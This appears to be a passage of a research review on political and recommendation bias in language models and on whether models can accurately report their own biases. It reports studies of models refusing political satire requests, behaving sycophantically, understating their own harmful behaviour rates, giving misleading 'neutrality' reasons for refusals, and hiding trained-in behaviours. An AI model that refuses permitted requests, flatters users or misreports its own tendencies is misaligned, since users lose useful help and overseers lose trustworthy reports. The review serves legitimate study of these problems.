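Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires, which people rarely give to a chatbot. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed twelve studies that applied the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them instructed the models to choose one of the test's four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

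Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction and gave the test to ten models. Four gave no valid answer to any of the 62 propositions, and even the most compliant one failed to choose about a quarter of the time. In a sample of these invalid answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Requiring a choice hides how often models don't choose, as it did in the forced rankings of countries.

Forced answers were also unstable. GPT-3.5 scored further left and more libertarian when asked to "state" its opinion than when asked how it "perceives" the proposition. The two positions were further apart than those the test's website shows for Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

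The experiment most relevant to advice replaced the multiple-choice format with requests such as writing a blog post, but still told the models to take a clear side. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority answer on 19 of the 62 propositions and a Mistral model on 23. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so the multiple-choice format may encourage models to agree. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes went from left to right. These two models' multiple-choice answers were more left-leaning than their essays.

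Researchers keep using the test partly because short, fixed-format answers take less computation. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) kept the fixed format because it involved millions of answers, and longer responses would have taken too much computation. It presents its results as positions on the questionnaire, and such results don't support broader claims.

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a larger and more realistic test. They took 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots, removed the subject from each to make a template, and inserted 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative versions. For example, "Write a blog about" might be followed by "capitalism", "capitalism being good" or "capitalism being bad". They ran a sample of 1,000 templates on eight models and classified the stance of every answer.

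When prompts were worded neutrally, each model took one stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of 212 issues. Its usual stance was favourable or unfavourable on 111 of those, and neutral or mixed on nearly all the rest. It rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently supported gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, though Americans disagree about those too. The models' stances were very similar. One of the few clear exceptions was the Chinese model Qwen, which wrote much more favourably about China's political system than the others did.

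*IssueBench* compares the models' answers on 20 of its issues with the votes of self-described Democrats and Republicans on an American opinion website. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17. On the death penalty, Democrats split almost evenly, while all the models opposed it. The voters were volunteers and the 20 issues may not be representative, but the result does not depend on forcing the models to choose between fixed answers.

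Users can usually override a model's default stance. When told to write favourably about each of 212 issues, GPT-4o-mini consistently did so for 167. When told to write unfavourably, it consistently did so for 197. The stronger its default stance on an issue, the harder it was to get the opposite one.

A model's recommendations can differ from the views it expresses in essays. Advice that researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada collected suggests that a model can write warmly about cutting emissions without recommending electric cars freely.

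### Existing policies and new ones

*AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (University of Waterloo, 2026) describes a study in which a Waterloo team put about 55,000 prompts on cars, recipes, home heating and policy to 11 models. The models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where most people already buy them, than to users in Canada. In both countries, the models recommended electric cars less often than people buy them.

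ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) used paired policy questions to test whether chatbots favour existing policies. In one example, a political staffer asked whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against it. When the staffer instead described the pause as existing policy and asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it. The team wrote 24 such scenarios and presented each as both a new plan and an existing one, at every trade-off from 1% to 100%. Six models produced 28,800 answers, which another model sorted.

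The models backed a plan about 70% of the time when it was presented as already existing and about 34% of the time when it was presented as new. If only merit mattered, the two figures would be equal. Their average is 52%, so the models had no strong overall preference for or against the plans, and the framing moved their answers 18 points to either side of that average. Only 6.2% of the variation came from differences between models.

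DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, puts the effect at "7.5 times more likely", but 7.5 is an odds ratio. In the pooled results, the models supported a plan 70% of the time if it already existed and 34% of the time if it did not, so existing plans were about twice as likely to get support. These percentages give an odds ratio of (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (34 ÷ 66), or about 4.5. The higher figure presumably comes from a statistical analysis that compares each scenario with its own counterpart.

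Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, because people know more about how it works and repealing it has costs. Seth Wynes, one of the researchers, says such caution may be good in medicine but is a problem for the climate, because the status quo produces high emissions. A general tendency to answer "no" could also explain the wind-turbine example, since the chatbot rejected the proposed change both times. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models facing moral dilemmas had a yes–no bias that people lack, and a stronger preference for inaction than people have.

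The cause of the effect is unknown. Models may have learned it from people who write about policy, who often demand more justification for change than for continuity, or post-training may have made the models cautious. The effect isn't universal, as the Waterloo team found no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or heating. It could favour the left in one country and the right in another, depending on which side's policy is already in place.

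### Criticism of presidents and kings

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) also found a pattern that a left-right scale doesn't capture. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) don't. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

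Refusal rates differed widely between models, which the average does not show. Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, and GPT-5.2 refused requests about restrictive and permissive places about equally often. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and none about permissive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16%, respectively. Claude produced all five requested flyers against both Donald Trump and King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand.

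These refusals aren't evidence that the models approve of autocrats. When asked whether the user should support a government, the models that answered were more likely to say yes for permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but they usually cited the danger to the protester. That advice may be sensible for someone in Bangkok, but it makes less sense for a user who wants a flyer and lives in Australia, where the Board ran its tests.

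Local law doesn't explain the whole pattern. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places, possibly because Taiwan's relations with China are sensitive. The Oversight Board could not tell whether the differences come from training data, post-training or deliberate restrictions. Training data is a plausible source. AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) points out that American models are vulnerable to foreign controls when they learn from non-English text that governments have influenced.

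### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025, while the Trump administration was intensifying a campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One prompt might ask for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other for the opposite argument. A model does well if it engages equally with both. Anthropic also measures whether the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

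By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly even-handed, about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a summary by Plushcap. Claude also did the grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, and that GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for polite, neutral responses that didn't do what the user had asked.

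OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses realistic, open-ended prompts. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. OpenAI's test excludes answers that use web search, so it misses any bias that comes from the choice of sources.

The main objection is that each company defines neutrality and then tests its own model against that definition. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Its test covers American politics, and someone has to choose which topics have two sides that deserve equal treatment. The Oversight Board's results show that this choice matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did well on American left-right pairs, was among the least even-handed models when the pairs were a British king and a Thai king.

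Paired prompts also specify which side the model should argue. A model could pass by writing equally good essays for and against gender-inclusive language, yet still support it whenever the user names no side. *IssueBench* found defaults of this kind. People who ask for advice normally don't name a side, so the default matters more to them. A model can also avoid a lopsided recommendation by making none. The Oversight Board observed that Claude models tended to decline requests for a political opinion and offer facts or several perspectives instead. This is even-handed, but less useful to a voter who wants help deciding.

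Publishing a method lets others check it and propose a different standard. Outside researchers are less reassuring than the developers. A Danish team tested several leading chatbots in February and March 2026 and concluded that people should not use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

### Evidence or defect

Some people see a left-leaning default as a by-product of accuracy. If the evidence on a question favours one side, an accurate model will appear to take that side. Fulay and colleagues (2024), cited in *IssueBench*, found that models trained to be truthful tend to lean left. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats support it. An even split is also not always desirable, since hardly anyone wants a model to be neutral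 about racism or domestic violence. Ceron and colleagues decline to call for politically balanced corpora, partly because giving every opinion equal room would mean including defences of Nazism.

Those who see a defect reply that evidence can't settle many of the issues on which models take sides. Research can estimate whether the death penalty deters murder, but not whether the state has the right to execute a murderer. *IssueBench* compares models with voters on 20 issues, and on 10 of them the models were more extreme than the supporters of either party. Accuracy can't easily explain this when the issue is mainly one of values. The link between truthfulness and a left lean may also arise because the statements that developers label as true cover some topics more than others. The people who write online, or rate answers for a developer, also have no special authority over the values of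 everyone who asks a model for advice.

Each side has the better argument for a different part of a typical question. How much a carbon tax would reduce emissions is an empirical question, and a model that averaged two parties' claims would be less accurate. Whether the reduction is worth higher fuel bills depends on how much someone cares about each. A model can answer the first part and leave the second to the user. In the invented example of the two cars, it could recommend the electric one to anyone who gives emissions more than 40% of the weight. People who think everyone should give emissions at least that much weight would still find this answer too neutral.

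## What a model can say about its own biases

Two language models with opposite skews in their training data could both answer a user's question about their biases with "My training data over-represents American technology firms." In the first model's corpus, these firms might get three times the coverage that their share of world business warrants, while in the second model's corpus they might get only a third of the warranted coverage.

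The first model is right and the second is wrong, but neither needed any information about itself to give this answer. Both corpora presumably contain some of the many texts people have written about bias in AI systems, so both models can repeat the usual complaint.

A model's correct answer to a question about its own tendencies is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. The evidence would be stronger if the answer changed with the tendency, with the second model answering that its data under-represents these firms. An answer counts as introspection only if it draws on the model's own internal state and not just on general knowledge about AI.

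The case against relying on self-reports of bias has four premises:

1. A bias is a property of many answers compared with a reference standard, and no single answer contains it.
2. Training does not reward a model for keeping track of how often it gives each answer.
3. A model learns what counts as neutral from the same corpus that may have skewed it.
4. A self-report is itself an output of the model, so it can lean too.

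An accurate report is still possible, but if the premises hold, a model has no obvious way to arrive at one. Its reports should then mostly reflect what people write about AI models in general, a prediction researchers can test.

### Twelve models predict their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested it on twelve model entries from six developers. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning.

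The study used nine evaluations of behaviours such as lying under pressure and treating people differently according to their demographic group. Each one measures how often a model shows a behaviour under a range of conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model drops a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. The model estimates its own rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates. A model can score well even if all its estimates are too low, as long as they are higher for the subjects in which it gives way more often.

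A good score alone would not show self-knowledge, because a model could predict its own behavior from knowing how AI models usually behave. So Blandfort and Pawar also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well the other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behavior.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
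|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

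When the models were given only a description, their reports about themselves were almost useless. Giving them the exact questions helped, but it helped about as much when they were asked about AI agents in general. The gap between the two scores (0.24 and 0.28) is within the margin of error, so asking a model about itself had no detectable benefit. Each model's answers about itself also matched other models' behaviour (0.25) nearly as well as its own (0.27). The models seem to have a rough theory of how AI assistants in general behave. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

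A model can only show self-knowledge where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there was to know with the formula

1 − (r ÷ c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.45 and c is 0.9, for example, three quarters of the reliable variation is specific to the model. For accuracy on exam questions the share was only about 0.04, because models find the same subjects hard, and a failure of self-knowledge there means little. In tests of whether an airline's AI agent breaks company policy under pressure from a customer, it was about 0.97. The models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of just 0.11 with how often they broke the policy. That test is a hard one, though, since the models saw only the opening of a long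 interaction.

The evaluation closest to biased advice concerns yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and parole. It measures how much more or less often a model decides in favour of an applicant from a given group than in favour of a 40-year-old white man. Models differed a good deal on this measure, so there were differences for self-reports to reflect. When models were given only a description of the evaluation, the correlation between their self-reports and the measured gaps was −0.11. It was 0.26 both when they were given the exact questions and when they were asked about AI agents in general.

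One result on this evaluation is more favourable to self-knowledge. When models saw the exact questions, their answers correlated weakly (0.15) with their own bias, even after allowing for how other models behaved. Blandfort and Pawar caution that some general skill in reading the questions could also produce this result. This evaluation also excluded five of the twelve entries because their measured gaps were too noisy.

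None of the nine evaluations measures skewed recommendations, and the results might not apply to them. Models from different developers often recommend the same things, as they did in the drug study, so a stock answer about what AI models tend to favour would often be true of the model giving it. It could warn a user about a common bias, but it would miss any bias peculiar to that model.

### A bias is spread over many answers

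A reply that recommends city A reads the same whether the model names A in 40% of its answers or in 95%, so the rate can be measured only across many answers. A model could collect these by calling a copy of itself, but that would be a test rather than a self-report.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a paired test, in which only the biasing detail changes, can identify a bias in a single decision. That is impossible with people, because they can't forget what they have read. But the test still takes two answers, and its standard is the decision the model makes when it can't see the detail.

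A more serious objection is that a single reply can sometimes reproduce a pattern found across thousands of replies. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five frontier models' preferences among 72 entities to which a user might donate. They asked each model to choose between the two entities in every possible pair, five times for each of the 2,556 pairs, and turned the choices into a ranking. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities in a single reply. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model.

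These preferences also predicted the models' advice. In separate conversations, Slama and colleagues asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to, and the resulting rankings correlated with the stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. This is the best evidence that a model can state in advance what it will recommend, and unlike the nine evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves*, it concerns recommendations directly.

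Agreement between a model's stated preferences and its recommendations is not yet a report of bias, because a model that ranks an entity first has not reported that it ranks the entity too high. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, so close agreement is better evidence of stable answers than of self-knowledge. The study also didn't test whether one model's preferences predict another model's advice equally well. A ranking gives the order of the options but not how strongly the model favors them, so a model that names its top choice 40% of the time could produce the same list as one that names it 95% of the time.

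The models' preferences predicted little about their behavior in tasks other than giving advice. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Only two models did better for entities they preferred, and their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities.

### Training does not check self-descriptions

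*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) asked a small Llama model how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. The model replied that it would not respond to requests that invoke stereotypes. It then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers when a user asked for one.

Pres and colleagues attribute such mismatches to training, which usually scores each output in isolation. A sensible-sounding description of the model's policy can therefore earn a high score whether or not the model follows that policy elsewhere. Detecting the mismatch requires comparing answers to different prompts. Similarly, a rater who reads "I try to suggest universities from all over the world" can judge whether this is a good policy, but can't check whether the model follows it without seeing the model's other suggestions.

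However, models acquire many abilities that nobody deliberately rewarded, and access to their own states could be one of them. In an experiment cited in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Lindsey (2025) planted the internal representation of a concept in a running model and found that models can detect and identify what was planted. Because the experimenter put the concept there, a correct report can't come from general knowledge about AI. Researchers dispute how far the ability goes. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites several replies, including Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic* (2026). A planted concept is also a momentary state, while a preference for American universities is a standing tendency that may leave no distinct trace when someone asks about it.

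Models also have some access to their own confidence. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* describes a game in which a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible. A model that could tell when it was likely to be wrong would pass those questions to its teammate. The best score was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relation between the model's choices and its knowledge and 1 means a perfect one, and part of that may come from surface cues such as question length. Confidence isn't much help in finding a bias, since a model may be most confident about the options it favours too much.

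*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) makes the most thorough case for introspection. Binder and colleagues asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the second letter would be an "a" or whether they would pick the option that brings in more money. Before fine-tuning, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

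To test whether a model predicts its own answers through introspection or ordinary learning from examples, researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Training on more examples did not close the gap. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often (35.4%) than the old (21.7%).

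The fine-tuned models could even report how often their answers had a given property. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" in 70% of cases, so a well-calibrated model asked to predict that letter would say "a" 70% of the time. In one test, training reduced the average gap between predicted and actual percentages from 23.0 to 8.7, though the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. Training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

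The claim that no single answer contains a rate is therefore too broad. For one fixed question, the rates are the model's next-token probabilities, and some training seems to let the model report them. But a bias usually extends over many questions in many wordings. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single computation represents a rate of this broader kind, which would explain why fine-tuning helps so much less with these rates.

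Binder and colleagues also report negative results that fit this view. The models could not predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story or the sentiment of a movie review. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted its own with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's with 76.5% accuracy. Most recommendations are long answers, and predicting a tendency to favour certain places or firms is more like predicting sycophancy than predicting the second letter of a word.

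Other researchers doubt that a self-advantage always means introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that differences in two models' training data or in how they learn may be enough for one to predict itself better. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explain their own internal workings better than other models do, including more capable ones. But it also found that a model explains another better the more similar the two are, and a model is most similar to itself. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues (2026) found that models predict their own temperature setting no better than they predict other models'.

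*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence from models that had no special training in self-prediction. It replaced a model's explanation of an answer with one from a different family of model that had given the same answer. In every family tested, the original explanations were more useful for predicting what the model would do next, so they do contain something specific to the model. But each explanation concerns one decision that the model has just made, and a user who asks about bias in the model's advice is asking about thousands of decisions that the model has no record of.

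### The standard comes from the same text

Even a model that had accurate figures for its own recommendation rates would need a reference standard to tell whether they were biased. Take the invented city from earlier, with 12% of new firms, 30% of mentions and 55% of recommendations. Suppose the model has the 55% figure and uses the city's share of mentions in its corpus to measure the city's real importance. It would detect the amplification, a factor of 1.83, but miss the data skew, which brings the total bias to a factor of 4.58. If it recommended the city 30% of the time, it would find no bias.

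Models' estimates of the world are sometimes biased in the same direction as their advice, as Trabelsi and colleagues found for AI as a field of study. A model that checked its advice against its own estimate of the field's size would therefore underestimate the bias in that advice.

There may be no correct estimate of a model's political bias. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political bias is not well defined because political neutrality isn't. Measured positions also depend on the method. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Exler and colleagues (2025) found that translating a German voting questionnaire into English moved models' positions by 3.5 points. A model that describes itself as neutral has not specified a questionnaire, a language or a country, and the position it treats as neutral may simply be the midpoint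 of the views in its training data.

A model trained on a skewed corpus can still have the information it needs to recognise the skew, because the corpus also includes census tables, trade statistics and many criticisms of Western bias. A model can know that a city hosts 12% of new firms even if 30% of the articles are about it, just as a person who reads only American newspapers can know that most people live in Asia. If a user asks, "Are you biased towards American universities?", the model has to decide what an unbiased answer would be. The user can instead supply the standard by asking, "American and British universities are about 19% of this ranking; what share of your suggestions do they make up?" The model would still have to know its own share, and the evidence for self-knowledge is weakest on this point.

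### Self-reports can lean too

Blandfort and Pawar found that naming the model in the question makes its answer more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates for themselves were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their estimates for AI agents in general. The difference was 0.09 when the models could see the exact test questions. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, the models gave themselves higher estimates, so they were not simply lowering every number for themselves. Naming the model made no difference on the demographic evaluation, perhaps because neither direction of bias is obviously more flattering.

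A constant understatement of 0.15 would do little harm, since anyone could add it back. But some models deny the behaviour altogether. Llama 3.3 70B put its rate of giving way to users at 0% for every exam subject, which leaves no usable estimate to correct. Asking a model about AI agents in general removes most of the understatement and predicts its behaviour at least as well, although the model is then no longer describing itself.

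Models also seem to differ in how much they overrate themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) had 24 models rate themselves on a 15-item altruism questionnaire and then make choices in 17 dilemmas, such as whether to keep $100 or donate it. On average, the models rated themselves at 77.5% and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and altruistic choices 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly underrated itself, at 81% against 85%.

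These gaps are less precise than they appear. An average rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale converts to 77.5%, (5.65 − 1) ÷ 6, but that figure doesn't predict how often the model will choose the altruistic option. The dilemmas also asked the model to advise a friend, and one can consistently be generous oneself and tell a friend to keep the money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap by a different method. In three games that set an individual's interest against the group's, models favoured their own payoff more than the preferences they had expressed separately would predict.

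Models can also generate text rejecting stereotypes that still affect their answers. Slama and colleagues cite *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai et al., *PNAS*, 2025) as evidence that such associations predict discriminatory decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found demographic associations inside models even where behavioural tests detected no disparity.

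The reasons that models give for declining to answer can also reflect bias. In the donation study, all five models refused more often for entities they ranked low. Slama and colleagues sorted the refusals by the reason given and found that three of the models cited a need to stay neutral in 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities. For the most-preferred quarter, they did so in 1% to 2% of refusals, and in nearly all the others they called the choice personal. A claim of neutrality from these models was therefore a sign that they ranked the entity low, although a user would naturally take it to mean that they had no preference.

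A model that consistently stays neutral is also hard for researchers to study. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared three models' stated principles with the ones that seemed to govern their decisions, and had to exclude Claude because it gave no consistent statement to compare. Asking a model to write out its reasoning doesn't solve this, since models can leave out the real reason.

### Rewarding accurate self-reports

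Several groups tried rewarding models for describing themselves accurately in 2026. *Self-CTRL* asks the model to describe its behaviour in one conversation, samples that behaviour in another, and rewards the model when the two match.

Pres and colleagues first tried it on imaginary coins, which are a good small-scale stand-in for skewed recommendations. They trained a model to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. For half of the coins, the training also included the probability itself. The model learned to produce flips in the right proportions for the other half too, but could not report those proportions. The researchers then rewarded it according to how well its stated probability, p, fitted its own flips. If a coin comes up heads in 70% of the flips, the reward per flip is

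0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is −0.69 if the model reports 0.5, −0.76 if it reports 0.9, and reaches its maximum of −0.61 if it reports 0.7. An accurate report earns the most. Pres and colleagues checked the result on ten coins that they had kept out of this stage. The fit between reported and actual rates, measured by R², rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving the average for every coin.

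So training can teach a model to report rates that nobody told it. But this may not extend to a preference for certain cities. A coin has one name and one number, and the model had practised flipping it in a fixed format, whereas the preference comes from a vast number of unrelated passages and shows up in questions about jobs, holidays and investments.

A reward for consistency can also change a model's behaviour to fit its description. When Pres and colleagues used such a reward with a model's rules about harmful requests, its failure rate on a standard safety test fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. Changing the behaviour might be the better outcome for a model that describes itself as fair to all regions, but "fair" is too vague to check, so the description would have to be more specific.

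Training on self-reports creates its own problem because it alters the model. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviours in the records, but the fine-tuning also changed those behaviours, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it. They didn't get better at predicting other kinds of behaviour.

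In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state whether its answer would change if they removed some part of the prompt, such as a hint from the user. They added a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, but some drift still occurred. When the old and new behaviour called for different statements, the model's statements matched its new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task, although every training example described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, they matched the old behaviour better. Internal changes that affected the model's answers also tended to affect its statements about those answers, with a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that both had come to rely on the same internal mechanisms.

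Much of this work relies on hints that researchers plant in the prompt, and success there may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a method by Hase and Potts (2026) that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints and 2 on more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for odd behaviour in response to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts, and renaming two parameters cut this to 1 in 30. Models trained to predict the effects of such edits improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models do this by introspection. The approach is also limited as a way to find unknown biases, because the questioner must already suspect a particular detail to ask about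 it.

*Introspection Adapters* studies whether a model can answer the open-ended question "Do you have any unusual tendencies?" Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each with a different planted behaviour. One behaviour, always choosing to buy the cheapest home, resembles a skewed recommendation. They then trained a single small add-on, the adapter, to make any of these copies describe its planted behaviour. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models described their planted behaviours correctly less than 10% of the time, and larger ones did no better than small ones. With it, the smallest model was correct 37.7% of the time and the largest 77.3% on behaviours that the adapter had not seen in training.

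The adapter also worked on models that other researchers had trained to hide what they do. On 56 such models, an AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Even very simple adapters had some effect, so Shenoy and colleagues think the models already contain the information and need only a little help to report it. That would mean ordinary training leaves models with knowledge about themselves that they don't normally report.

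Two findings make the adapter less promising for biases that come from pretraining. First, it has a high rate of false positives, and often describes behaviours from its own training set when applied to a model with no planted behaviour. Second, it is worse at reporting behaviours that the model had before the adapter was trained. When Shenoy and colleagues added a behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22% to 26% of answers, compared with 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already in the model on which they trained the adapter. A lean towards American firms picked up in pretraining would also be in the starting model, so the lower rates are the relevant ones.

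Two models with opposite skews would make a good test of any such method. Researchers could continue pretraining two copies of an open model, one on articles that often mention American technology firms and the other on articles that rarely do. After checking that the copies' recommendations had diverged, they could ask each copy what it favours. If both gave the same answer, that answer would not depend on either copy's actual bias.

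## What changes when a model tests itself or is tested by another model

A model that can prompt a fresh copy of itself can ask the copy a question and read the answer, instead of predicting what it would say. The weakness of self-reports then matters much less, because the evidence is the model's behaviour rather than its description of that behaviour.

### Imagining ignorance and creating it

Brian Christian and Matan Mazor compared the two approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They used 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and in which "yes" is always the favourable answer. Each scenario had nine versions. Eight covered every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and the ninth mentioned neither gender nor race. The model's answer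 to the ninth version is its blind answer, and they judged its other eight answers against it.

Each answer's score is its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 50% scores 0, and one that gives it 95% scores about 2.9. The error is the absolute difference between an answer's score and the blind answer's score. An error of 1 means the odds are off by a factor of about 2.7.

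| Instruction to the model | Average error, GPT-4.1 | Average error, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Consider only a redacted version, with the original still in the conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing race and gender | 9.24 | 5.46 |

With no instruction, the personal details typically changed GPT-4.1's odds by a factor of about 47. When the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing them, the factor was about 10,000. An error that large would not necessarily reverse a decision. If the odds without the details were 100,000 to 1 in favour of "yes", they would still be about 10 to 1 in favour.

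The first two instructions and the last made the models look fairer on average by narrowing the gaps between groups, but individual answers moved further from the blind ones. Both models still favoured Black applicants. In one scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men by default and clearly favoured women when asked to imagine not knowing the applicant's gender.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for querying a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 used it in 35% of cases when asked what it would have decided without the details, in 24% when told to ignore them, and almost never when told not to discriminate. Its prompts to the copy never stated the person's race or gender outright, but 18% to 33% of them, depending on the instruction, contained a gendered pronoun. Most of Qwen's prompts also contained one.

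The researchers gave both models a blind answer from a correctly redacted prompt, and both usually adopted it. Their errors fell below the level seen with no instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

The models overrode the copy more often when the user had a stake in the answer. In a second experiment, the user gave both sides of a dispute, such as one with a roommate, and asked whose side the model would take. The blind copy saw the same two accounts without learning which was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, siding with users to please them. But the final model's prompt still shows which side is the user's, so the original bias may simply have acted again. Software that passed the copy's verdict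 straight to the user would avoid the problem under either explanation.

Both models are several generations old. Current models probably use such tools more readily, so the rates of use are the results least likely to still hold.

### When there is nothing to delete

Self-blinding can reveal a bias triggered by a detail in the prompt, but not one that comes from the model's parameters. Suppose a user asks where to found a company, and the model names the invented city from earlier in 55% of its answers. The prompt contains no biasing detail to remove, and a fresh copy has the same parameters, so it would also name the city about 55% of the time.

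Hiding the names of the options would extend the method a little. The model could collect rents, wages and survival rates for ten cities, replace the names with letters and prompt a copy of itself to choose one. If the choice changed when the names were restored, the names must have influenced it beyond the listed facts. However, the model would still choose the cities and the facts, and the copy might recognize a famous city from its figures.

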